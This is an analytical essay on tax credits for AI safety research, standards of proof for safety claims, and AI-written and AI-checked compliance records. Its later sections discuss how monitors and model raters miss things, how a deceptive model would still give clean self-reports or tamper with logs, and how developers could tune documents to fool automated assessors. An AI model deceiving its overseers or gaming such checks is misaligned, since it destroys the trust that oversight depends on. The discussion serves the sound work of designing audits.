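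The group wanted Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget package. Congress can pass tax measures in such a package with a simple majority, which Faivre and Cen consider a significant advantage of using the tax code. Axios also expected lawmakers to accept financial incentives more easily than new regulation. The package became law in July 2025 without the credit. One of the more recent proposals Fortune (2026) describes is an AI tax credit that would pay companies up to $2,500 per employee a year to train their workers in AI skills.

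In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety, and argue that the gap persists because the companies keep the profits while everyone shares the worst risks. Their scheme would give a tax credit for safety research, offer incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and recover tax benefits from unsafe developers to spend on public safety work. The 2025 draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), also listed escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism.

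### What the 25% would be worth

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the first proposal with a hypothetical developer, Matrix, that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. The paper takes 25% of the $40 million and calls the resulting $10 million "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. But a credit reduces the tax bill directly, while an exemption only reduces taxable income. At the 21% federal corporate rate, Matrix would owe $210 million without any benefit, $200 million with a $10 million credit, and $207.9 million with a $10 million exemption.

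| Version of the benefit | Calculation | Value to Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all qualifying spending | 25% × $40 million | $10 million |
| Exemption for $10 million of income | 21% × $10 million | $2.1 million |
| Credit on the increase only, if Matrix spent $30 million the year before | 25% × ($40 million − $30 million) | $2.5 million |
| Existing research credit, if Matrix averaged $30 million over the previous three years | 14% × ($40 million − $15 million) | $3.5 million |

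The last row assumes that all $40 million meets the ordinary research rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to complement the existing one, but the memo doesn't specify whether a firm could claim both on the same dollar. In *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (U.S. Tax Court, 2023), a biotechnology company had expenses that qualified for both the research credit and a credit for rare-disease drugs, and it chose the rare-disease credit for them. If Matrix also had to choose, the exemption and the increase-only credit would both be worth less than the benefit it can already claim, so neither would give it a reason to keep extra records.

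The condition about the previous year's spending could also encourage firms to relabel other work as safety work. Haykel applies the 25% to the full $40 million, so a firm that spends more than it did the previous year seems to get the credit on all its safety spending. A firm that spent $30 million last year would then get nothing for spending $29.9 million this year, but about $7.5 million for spending $30.1 million. It could gain that $7.5 million by relabeling $200,000 of ordinary engineering. When China set a similar threshold for a tax break, many firms reported spending just above it.

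Crediting only the increase would remove this jump but leave a weak incentive. An extra dollar of research this year would earn 25 cents and raise next year's baseline by a dollar, which would cost the firm 25 cents next year if its spending kept growing. At an interest rate of 8%, the firm's real gain is

0.25 × (1 − 1/1.08) = $0.0185

or less than two cents. The existing credit weakens this effect by using half the average of three earlier years as its baseline.

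### Would developers keep better records?

Matrix would certainly keep records to claim a $10 million credit, but mostly of what it spent and who did the work. The credit's conditions about publication and a safety framework are more interesting to outsiders. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the framework condition would now add little for those developers.

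The publication rule could add much more. Haykel argues that it would give third parties a straightforward way to judge whether the credit was producing meaningful research. Its value would depend heavily on standards that the agencies would still have to write. Reviewers would benefit from a rule that required the test plan, the model version and all the failures, but not from one that allowed a two-page summary.

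A developer could also choose which projects to claim. If a $300,000 test of its filter went badly, it could leave the test out of its claim and publish nothing. It would lose a $75,000 credit, a small sum for a company about to release a product.

Developers that lose money owe no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives them nothing that year. Rare-disease companies have the same problem. Most have no revenue while testing a drug, according to Leyton's *Standalone Value, Transactional Survivability, and Diligence Readiness under IRC § 45C*, and they can carry an unused credit back one year or forward twenty. A $10 million credit that a firm can't use for five years is worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% annual discount rate.

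Haykel suggests in a footnote that loss-making developers could get a refundable, transferable or tradeable credit. With a refundable credit, the government pays the firm in cash, so even a firm without profits could gain from a false claim. Letting the firm sell the credit to a profitable company might produce more credible records. In the existing American market for clean-energy credits, the buyer generally has to pay if the IRS later finds that the credit was too large, so buyers have good reason to examine the seller's files first. A buyer of Matrix's credit would have the same reason, but it would only need to check whether the IRS would accept the expenses, not whether the filter worked.

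### Could the IRS check the records?

Faivre and Cen point out that the tax system already has independent public auditing, which many newer forms of AI regulation lack. IRS examiners are good at checking claims against payrolls and invoices, but they would have more trouble deciding which work counts as safety work.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million training a model to follow instructions more precisely. The model becomes better at refusing hazardous requests and also more useful to paying customers. A 25% tax credit would be worth $250,000 if the developer attributes 10% of the cost to safety and $1.5 million if it attributes 60%, and the invoices would be identical in both cases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) calls this the most serious objection to subsidies for safety research. It cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks were heavily correlated with general capability,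 which lets a company present general capability gains as progress on safety.

He replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially when they would risk damaging their reputations. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that developers would spend the subsidy on more powerful models, but it doesn't address relabelling, which takes no elaborate scheme. A developer can do the work it had already planned, describe $10 million of it as safety research and collect $2.5 million. The government gets less for its money the more the developer wanted to do the work anyway.

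According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also reply that they would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending, such as alignment research, robustness testing and training staff in secure design, and refine them as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability over safety. They are right that a subsidy doesn't need perfect definitions, as the ordinary research credit has shown for decades. But broad categories are easier to verify mainly because they include more of what companies already do. For example, an examiner can easily confirm that an engineer attended a security course, but would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

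Arbel writes that the law review article also proposes attestations (signed statements about how the work was done) and audit mechanisms designed around the problem. An automatically generated summary of the 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), on his website lists mandatory safety documentation, emerging industry benchmarks and the IRS's experience with research claims. Detailed documentation would help most, if developers wrote it during the work. The IRS's experience is less relevant because its examiners have learned to separate research from routine work, which doesn't help them separate a better filter from a more persuasive chatbot when both can be research. An attestation would give the IRS a named person to question, but the signer would face the same difficulty in dividing the $10 million.

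Computing power would need separate rules. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* explains that the existing credit covers some rented computers, but not if the firm is their "primary user". The Treasury wanted to stop firms from renting their own computers back to themselves. A developer that reserves a whole cluster could count as its primary user even if someone else owns it, and OpenAI has asked for a change to the rule.

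If a safety credit covered computing, developers would have to log how much computing each project used. In 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, and Arbel writes that the team ended up with 1% to 2%. With a quarterly log checked by somebody outside OpenAI, outsiders could have seen the difference long before the team broke up.

Narotzki adds that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and might need extensive retraining or outside help. Under the first proposal, the IRS could consult NIST on what counts as alignment research, but would still need someone who could read a developer's code and judge whether a particular project qualified.

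### What outsiders would learn

Federal law generally forbids the IRS to disclose tax returns or what it learns from examining them. If an examiner audited Matrix's claim, the public wouldn't learn whether the records were in order unless Matrix announced the result or a dispute over it went to court. This also weakens Arbel's point about reputation, because customers can't punish a company for a false claim they never learn of. Congress could fix much of this by granting the credit only to developers that agree to publish the amount they claim, the projects it covers and the result of any audit.

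Even with full publication, the credit would reward spending regardless of results. A developer could keep flawless records and get $10 million for a $40 million filter that stops 90% of hazardous requests, while one that spent $4 million on a filter that stops 99% would get $1 million.

More money for safety might not make the industry safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) uses an economic model of competing developers. In this model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat better can often be harmful. A more recent model, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, suggests that extra resources may help where there are few competitors, because developers can then spend more on safety as well as capability.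 Both results depend on assumptions about how companies race, but they show that a correct record of extra safety spending can't establish whether the spending reduced the risk.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers would tie the money more closely to results. In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, a developer would lose earlier tax benefits if its systems later had significant safety failures. This threat would be modest if the credit were small. If Matrix had a 2% chance of such a failure, its expected loss on a $10 million credit would be $200,000.

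A tax credit could also make records worse. If disclosing a lapse like Anthropic's eleven-month gap could cost a company several years of credits, its staff would have a reason to describe the lapse as minor or not look for it. A rule that took back the credit only when a developer had concealed a lapse would avoid this.

The incentive for buyers is tied more closely to evidence about the product, because a customer could claim it only for a system that an outside body had certified. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit per token, the unit of text by which many AI services charge. He expects foreign developers to seek the certificate too, just as foreign appliance makers adapted their products to American energy-efficiency rules. But certifying a model would be harder than certifying a refrigerator, whose electricity use a laboratory can measure, because there is no agreed measure of whether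 a model might deceive its developer. Arbel acknowledges that the criteria are incomplete, and would begin with common-sense requirements, updated once or twice a year.

The buyers' credit could also be far more expensive than the research credit. If American customers spent $20 billion a year on certified systems, a 10% credit would cost the Treasury $2 billion. With so much money at stake, developers would press hard for certificates that are easy to get.

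Governments could instead reward developers for passing an outside check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025), which opened in September 2025, is a forecasting question on whether either country will give tax incentives to companies whose models pass an independent security audit. Because developers would have to pass the audit, not just spend money on safety work, the quality of the evidence behind the tax benefit would depend on the auditor. The IRS would only have to confirm that the audit certificate was genuine.

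### How the orphan drug credit divides the work

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Its tax credit is useful here because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than the IRS, decides which diseases are rare when it designates a drug as an orphan drug. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must show that it can't expect to recover its costs.

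The credit is 25% of the cost of qualifying clinical tests, according to Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. Under the text of the law in Tax Notes, the tests must take place after the FDA designates the drug and before the FDA approves it. The company to which the designation applies must run the tests or have them run on its behalf, and they count only to the extent that they relate to the designated disease.

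Suppose a company spends $8 million testing a drug, $3 million of it before designation. Of the remaining $5 million, $1 million goes on a different disease. The credit is

0.25 × ($8 million − $3 million − $1 million) = $1 million

An IRS examiner can check most of this from contracts, trial plans and dates, without knowing much medicine. The FDA decides separately whether the drug works, when it approves or rejects it.

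An AI version could have the Commerce Department, which already employs AI safety researchers, designate eligible projects before any spending on them counted toward the credit. A developer that wanted to study whether a smaller filter could catch reworded biology requests would submit the question, the planned tests and the pass mark. The IRS would then check the project's payroll and computing bills. Tax officials would not have to make the hardest judgement, which is deciding what projects qualify, but Commerce would still have to decide how much of a dual-purpose project was eligible.

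Designation would also create a dated plan that the developer couldn't rewrite after seeing the results. If Commerce published the list of designated projects and a developer reported findings from only 36 of its 40, reviewers would know to ask about the other four. This plan may be the most useful record a safety credit could produce, and it would come from the designation rather than the tax return.

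Drugs are an easier case. Officials can count patients, but deciding whether an AI project is mainly about safety takes judgement. Drug trials last for years, so a few months' wait for designation is tolerable, while an AI developer may finish an experiment before an official reads the application. Above all, an AI filter has no equivalent of FDA approval; Narotzki notes that AI safety lacks the clear regulatory endpoints of drug development. Designation and a tax audit could together prove that a developer spent money on eligible work, but an evaluator would still have to test the filter.

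Designation can also cover more than some lawmakers want. BIO's *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021) reports that House Democrats proposed in 2021 to deny the credit for drugs the FDA had already approved for another use. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, opposed the change. An AI developer could similarly seek designation for a technique it already sold by proposing a slightly different use.

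The Orphan Drug Act's results don't show how well its tax credit worked. The FDA has approved more than 650 orphan drugs since 1983, according to BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress*, but designation also brings an exemption from fees and seven years without direct competition after approval. That protection may well have mattered more to companies than the credit did. Congress later cut the credit from 50% to 25%, and Congress Docket's *Cameron’s Law* (2025) describes a bill to restore the old rate.

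### Proof rules without a credit

A regulator, an auditor or a customer could adopt the useful parts of the tax rules as a standard for safety records, even without a tax benefit.

| Practice in tax cases | Version for a safety claim |
|---|---|
| The claimant must prove its claim | A reviewer treats the claim as unsupported until the developer produces evidence |
| The firm ties each expense to a named product or process | The developer ties each result to a named version of the model and filter |
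| Judges trust ordinary business records more than a later study | Original transcripts and dated plans count for more than a summary written for the reviewer |
| A court estimates the amount only after the firm proves that research took place | A reviewer accepts an estimate only after the developer proves that it ran the test |
| A firm may claim for part of a product if it kept separate records | A developer may fall back on a narrower claim, such as one about biology requests in English |

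Other tax rules would be harmful or useless in a safety standard. The rule excluding routine quality control, for example, could leave out the test of the finished filter. The rule that 80% of the work must be experimentation has no purpose outside tax law. A safety standard would also have to require a complete list of test runs and a measure of the outcome, because a firm can prove an expense without either.

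A firm that can't prove a tax claim loses money, so without a credit, unsupported safety claims would need some other penalty. A regulator could refuse to count a safeguard the developer can't document when deciding whether a model meets its threshold, or an auditor could publish a list of unsupported claims. Neither should treat an unsupported claim as false, because a developer with poor records may still have an effective safeguard. The developer should be able to rerun the test and keep proper records.

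Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". Rules of proof wouldn't settle that, but with them developers would at least know what evidence to have ready for the secretary.

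A bipartisan group of House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would combine incident reports and risk plans with reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. The reviews would vary with a company's revenue and resources, and a new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the assessors all used the same standards of evidence, readers could compare their reports.

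Neither plan would be easy to enact. Reuters considered the Senate measure unlikely to pass because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. A tax credit would be easier politically because companies would welcome it, but at least one large developer has accepted a duty without being paid for it. X-Risk Daily (2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside safety audits in Illinois in May 2026. The state enacted them two months later.

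Documentation rules would also cost the government less if they were separate from the credit. Suppose a safety test costs $300,000 to run and $15,000 to document. A 25% credit on both would cost the Treasury $78,750, and much of that might go to a developer that would have run the test anyway. Reimbursing a small developer for all of its documentation would cost $15,000. Reimbursement wouldn't persuade a developer to run a test it had planned to skip, so a government that wanted more tests would also have to require them or pay for them.

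## Records written and checked by AI systems

Documenting a $300,000 safety test might cost $15,000, most of which would pay people to collect evidence, write it up and check it. Software already does some of this work, and language models can do more of it every year. How much a reader should trust the resulting record depends on which of these tasks the software did.

Software can do four jobs in documenting and checking a safety test, each with its own typical mistakes. In the test where the filter refused 490 of 500 hazardous requests, a program can save the 500 transcripts as the test runs. A language model can then summarise them for the system card, and another can compare the summary with the transcripts. A model can also judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a safety claim.

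| Job | Typical mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing evidence | A gap that looks like a quiet period | Logging was off during one run, and no entry records that |
| Drafting a report | A statement with no evidence behind it, or a missing failure | The draft adds that biologists reviewed the ten failures, when nobody did |
| Checking a report against evidence | Approval of a false or incomplete report | The checker confirms the 490 refusals but never receives the abandoned runs |
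| Judging whether the evidence is enough | Leniency, especially towards fluent writing | The judge accepts 500 blunt requests that no real attacker would send |

Capture is the easiest of these jobs to trust because a simple program can do it without a language model. Such a program tends to make the same mistake every time, so engineers can find and fix it. Judgement is the hardest to trust because experts may disagree about the right answer.

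### A ledger for the facts and a model for the prose

One way to stop a language model from inventing things is to let it write only from facts that other software has checked. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for businesses that use AI.

1. A small program logs in to one of the company's services, such as its cloud storage, with a credential that lets it read but not change anything.
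2. It reads the service's settings and turns each one into a pass, a fail or "untested".
3. It stores the result in a ledger with the time, an expiry date 90 days later and a fingerprint meant to reveal tampering. It then erases the credential from its memory.
4. Other software links the result to every rule it bears on, so that nobody has to collect the same evidence separately for each standard.
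5. When someone requests a report, the system selects the relevant results that passed and turns each into a short sentence, for example that a certain log is on.
6. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives these sentences with an instruction to act as an "elite compliance auditor" and use only this evidence. The system saves the text that comes back.

In April 2026 Bandara and colleagues ran the system on a workspace for a financial company called Acme, with connections to eight services. It found a custom AI model in use that was missing from the company's register. Automatic capture has an advantage here, because a person filling in a form might have forgotten the model or preferred not to mention it. The system also counted 43 email addresses and seven tax numbers in logs where they didn't belong. It presumably had to read the logs to find these, although Bandara and colleagues describe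 its checks as limited to settings. The system wrote the final summary in 3.1 seconds.

False statements can still enter the records at nearly every step. For example, a safeguard can be off even though its setting is on. This probably happened during Anthropic's eleven-month gap, when a separate flag disabled the filters. A program that read only the filters' own settings could have recorded a pass every day.

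A result can also be linked to the wrong rule. Bandara and colleagues count the personal data in Acme's logs as a violation of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is about human oversight. The finding may be accurate, and Acme may have broken another rule, but the legal conclusion looks mistaken, and a model told to trust the ledger would repeat it.

A report that includes only passes can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Two of Acme's eight services passed outright, and a report based on those two would leave out a storage folder that anyone on the internet could open. Bandara and colleagues describe the model as receiving only passes, but in their account of the trial it received the failures too. For our filter, that difference would determine whether the ten failures reached the model that wrote the report.

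The model can also add claims that aren't in the evidence, even when told to use nothing else. Bandara and colleagues describe no step that compares the finished text with the ledger. A description of a company's security normally covers details that no setting records, such as who responds to alerts at night, and a model asked for a complete document may make them up. Ji, whose chatbot filled gaps in the same way, argues that better search tools wouldn't help, because no tool can retrieve what nobody recorded. He recommends that software mark which parts an AI wrote and that a company's procedures specify who must verify them.

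Reviewers need to check even the totals. In the published results of the Acme trial, the rows for the eight services list five critical problems, but the total below them is four. The list of critical problems in the text omits the one at GitHub, where the company keeps its code. It's unclear whether a person or a program made this mistake. Reviewers can find it in a minute, but only if they have the rows and not just the summary.

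The fingerprint on each ledger entry covers the entry's number, its status and the workspace, but not the finding itself. For example, one entry records that three users had no second login check. If somebody changed "three" to "one", the fingerprint would still match. Including the finding in the fingerprint would fix this, as long as the fingerprints are also stored somewhere that person can't access.

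### Forms and fixed rules

A developer can report a refusal rate without using a language model. A program can copy the model version, the date, the number of requests and the number of refusals from the log into a fixed form. The developer can set it to print the form only if the failures are attached. Because the program only fills in blanks, it can't add other claims, such as that biologists reviewed the failures.

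Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer free templates of this kind for the documentation that the AI Act requires. Separate templates for data, models and finished applications together cover a system's whole life. The researchers filled them in for a set of images of skin tones, a network that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for building sites. These examples show that developers can use the templates, but not whether reviewers catch more problems with them, which is harder to test.

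*Governance-as-Code* goes further and replaces some human judgements with rules that a program can apply. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 such rules and publishes the pass marks. For our filter, a rule might be

refusals / requests ≥ 0.99

The filter scores 98%, below the 99% threshold, so it fails however well somebody describes it. The weakness of this approach is that the law rarely sets such thresholds, so whoever writes the rule has to choose them. The paper acknowledges that its rules depend on one reading of the law and that its eight measures of fairness will miss some biases. But a reader who thinks 99% is too low can see the number and object to it, which is difficult when a model has only judged the filter "adequate".

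### How well AI systems check documents

Researchers have tested several AI tools on documentation for the AI Act. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned the law's requirements into 65 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document includes installation instructions. They then used public IBM tutorials to draft documentation for two prototypes, one for approving loans and one for predicting medical spending. They left most of the tutorials' gaps unfilled, so the drafts lacked roughly half of the required information.

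They gave the drafts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and DoXpert, which finds the paragraphs most relevant to each question and passes only those to ChatGPT 4. The ChatGPT versions date from June 2023, several generations ago, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of mistake they made are still instructive. The published percentages imply the following counts for the two drafts together.

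| Tool | Gaps found, out of 67 | Items wrongly reported missing, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 58 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 |

Sovrano and colleagues rank DoXpert first because it made the fewest mistakes overall. A safety reviewer might reasonably prefer ChatGPT 4, which found ten more gaps, because a reviewer can clear up a false alarm in a few minutes but may never discover a missed gap. ChatGPT 3.5 was unsuitable for this job. In one answer, it stated that a document didn't explicitly mention installation instructions but still rated the question as well answered.

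The researchers then filled in missing details with DoXpert's help, and the documents grew from 9 and 10 pages to 21 each. Three legal experts answered the same 65 questions about each revised document. By majority vote, they answered "no" 16 times out of 130, and DoXpert caught only five of those. It agreed with the experts on 85% of the questions for one document and 97% for the other, but a tool that always answered "yes" would have scored 82% and 94%. ChatGPT 4 caught ten of the 16, as many as random answers did, and raised 58 false alarms.

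DoXpert did poorly partly because the researchers had already used it to improve the documents, so the remaining problems were mostly ones it couldn't detect. The same would happen if a developer used a tool to prepare its safety report and a reviewer then checked the report with the same tool.

One of the revisions shows a more basic limit, which is that DoXpert could detect a description of human oversight but could not determine whether the oversight took place. It had first reported that the loan document contained no assessment of human oversight. The researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and DoXpert changed its answer to "yes", although the loan system was a prototype built from tutorials.

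Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested ten newer models on a harder question, namely how likely a system is to comply with the law. They had a language model write 120 extracts of documentation for invented systems, many with deliberate violations. Legal experts rated each extract from 1 to 5, three to an extract, and the ten models did the same. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which one can write as

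κ = 1 − *D*/*D*₀

where *D* is the average squared difference between a model's ratings and the experts' median ratings, and *D*₀ is what that average would be if the ratings were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863 and was within one point of the experts on all but seven extracts. That is a large improvement on the 2023 models, though the tasks were different and the extracts were shorter than real documentation.

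Some of the models rated the extracts much too generously. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54% of them above the experts' median and only 2% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less generous but matched the experts' less well on every other measure. A developer that chooses both the model and the instructions can therefore choose how strict its checker is, so both belong in the evidence record.

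The experts also disagreed with each other, scoring one extract about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. No model can reliably match the correct answer while lawyers disagree about what that answer is, and the AI Act is so new that courts have yet to settle much of it.

The systems in the extracts were fictional, so nobody could have checked whether the documentation was true. Even a perfect score would show only that a model reads documentation as lawyers do. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documents to please an automated assessor. That is easier than fooling a person, because a developer can try many wordings on its own copy of the model before submitting one.

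The compliance checkers already available to businesses mostly don't examine evidence. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) studied twelve in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, and most were questionnaires without any AI. Ten covered the rules on which systems count as high-risk, but only four covered record-keeping. One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was better, but the objection contained no new evidence, and a user could just as easily object to a correct answer. Tao and colleagues also gave two models an identically worded question, which GPT-4o got wrong and GPT-5 got right.

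In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (November 2026), Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold put 110 questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five purpose-built ones. They concluded that specialist development alone did not guarantee better answers.

All these tests concern the wording of a law or whether a document satisfies it. By contrast, the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case used their knowledge of the CrowdStrike failure to challenge a central premise of the argument. A current model might well do the same, since its training data includes accounts of that failure. Researchers could test this by giving models safety cases with known flaws and counting how many flaws they find and how many sound arguments they wrongly reject.

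### A signature from the processor

A reviewer who doubts a developer's log could ask for a signature from the computer that ran the test. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves in *Attestable Audits* to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer.

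To test our filter, the auditor and a regulator would first agree on the 500 requests and the program that grades the answers. When the enclave starts up, the chip signs a fingerprint of the enclave's software with a secret key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor each check this signature, so they know that the enclave is running the agreed software and will not copy their files elsewhere. The developer then sends the encrypted model and filter to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted requests and grader. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result.

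It also issues a signed statement, which is roughly

signature(*H*(model), *H*(grader), *H*(requests), result)

where *H* stands for a fingerprint. The statement goes into a public log. If the developer later swaps the model, the fingerprints will no longer match. Customers can also use the model through an enclave that refuses to load any other version and signs each answer. That would settle one of the harder claims in a safety case, that the public gets the version that the developer tested, as long as the filter is part of the fingerprinted package.

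Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's enclaves and a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. It cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the graphics chip for this work, and the enclave roughly doubled that.

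Our 500-request test would take the enclave almost 23 hours and cost about $9, assuming each request and its answer came to 300 tokens. The size of the model is a bigger obstacle than the price. The researchers had to compress Llama to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions on one test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A filter that needs to stop 99% of requests could therefore pass in one version and fail in the other. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to cut the overhead to as little as five times. In mid-2025, however, such an enclave could not span several chips, as the largest models require.

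Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so a sceptic might not trust a test of an Anthropic model signed by Amazon's hardware. The developer could repeat the test on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which signature to believe, but each extra enclave is another place from which the model could leak.

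A signature can't show that the test was good, because the chip would sign a result from 500 poorly chosen requests just as it would sign one from 500 careful ones. A signature for one run also doesn't rule out others. A developer could try five filters on its own computers and take only the best to the enclave. If the developer has never seen the requests, it can't train the filter on them. This protection lasts for one test, or for as long as the requests stay secret and the developer can't infer them from repeated results.

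### When a model reports on its maker

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research its models lead, using ratings made by its own models. This is practical because the company has far too many projects for people to rate them all, and few outsiders are allowed to see them. But it means that a model rates work done by itself or closely related models, on instructions from a company with an interest in the result.

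The effect of a rater's mistakes can be large when the thing it looks for is uncommon. If models really lead a share π of the projects, and the rater recognises a fraction *s* of those and wrongly adds a fraction *f* of the others, the reported share is

*s*π + *f*(1 − π)

If π is 10%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the reported share is 13.5%. If the company then switches to a newer rater with an *f* of 10%, the reported share rises to 18%, although the work hasn't changed. People could estimate *s* and *f* by rating a random sample of projects themselves and comparing their answers with the rater's, and they would have to repeat this for every new rater. Without these two numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of a trend comes from the research and how much from the rater.

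Anthropic's review of its eleven-month gap raised a similar problem. People read only exchanges that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged, so nobody would have read a harmful one that it missed. Reading a random sample of the rest is a weak check for something so rare. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the harmful share could still plausibly be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. It would be better to plant a few hundred realistic harmful exchanges in the data and count how many the model finds. An outsider should write them, because the developer might choose exchanges it already knows its model can catch.

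Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of false claims, and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss the same one is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims get past both when their errors are independent, but 5.5% do when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two models from one company share much of their training and probably miss many of the same false claims. A model from a rival company would be more independent, though not completely, because developers train on much of the same public text.

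A model's testimony is weakest when the question is whether the model itself can be trusted. By Bayes' rule, a clean report changes the odds of deception by a factor of

P(clean report | deceptive) / P(clean report | honest)

An honest model with nothing to hide will nearly always give a clean report, and so will a model that hides its aims, so a clean report should barely change anyone's mind about which kind of model gave it. A model's admission that it or a copy of it tampered with a log is stronger evidence, because a deceptive model would have had a reason to keep quiet. Investigators should take such an admission seriously but still check the log, since models also make false confessions, especially when the question suggests one.

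A model's independence depends mostly on who is using it. If Anthropic selects the files, writes the instructions and decides whether to publish, the result is Anthropic's own statement, whichever model wrote it. If METR samples the logs, writes the instructions and plants errors to measure how much the same model misses, the model is a tool in an outside review. A Claude model might still judge Anthropic too leniently, but METR could test for that by giving it the same documents with the company's name changed.

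### Whether cheaper paperwork justifies stricter rules

Legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have argued that AI will make it much cheaper to comply with regulations, including those on AI. If so, the trade-off between safety and the burden on companies would be less severe, particularly for small firms that can't afford a compliance department. They suggest that lawmakers could pass a rule that takes effect only once AI systems can do most of the work of complying with it.

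Companies are already paying for such tools in other fields. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*, reports that Petual sells software for complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, the law whose audits proved so expensive for small firms, and claims more than 50 public companies as users. The sales show that firms want cheaper compliance, but only figures for their total costs, including auditors' fees, would show whether they are getting it.

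How much AI developers save depends on what a rule requires. If software removed 90% of the $15,000 cost of documenting our $300,000 test, the developer would save $13,500, or about 4% of the total. That supports stricter rules on keeping and sharing records. It adds little support for the argument that developers can afford to run more tests, unless AI also makes the tests themselves much cheaper. AI may make software that grades answers much cheaper, but it will probably save less on tests that need biologists.

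People also have to check what the software writes. Suppose someone takes 40 hours to write a report with 60 factual claims, and a reviewer takes five minutes to trace each claim to its evidence. The whole job takes 45 hours. After an hour of preparation, a model might produce a draft with 200 claims, which would take nearly 17 hours to check, so the company would still save more than half the time. But the model could just as easily produce 600 claims, and checking those would take 50 hours, longer than the whole job took without the model. In practice, the reviewer would probably skim. A regulator that wants accurate reports might do better to limit their length than to ask for more detail.

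Outside reviewers also have to do part of the checking. In the experiment by Sovrano and colleagues, each legal expert needed about 90 minutes for 21 pages, even though software had already checked the documents. A developer could send a regulator a 500-page report that took an afternoon to generate and would take a week to read. Regulators could use models to read it, but those models may miss the same false claims that the developer's checker missed.

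Length and polish used to be weak evidence that somebody had thought about a problem, and now they are almost no evidence of it. Automated text can lack useful content even when no language model wrote it. Tao and colleagues examined 48 reports from eight questionnaire tools and found 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should". Of these sentences, 168 gave no instruction that a developer could follow, and often just restated a legal duty.

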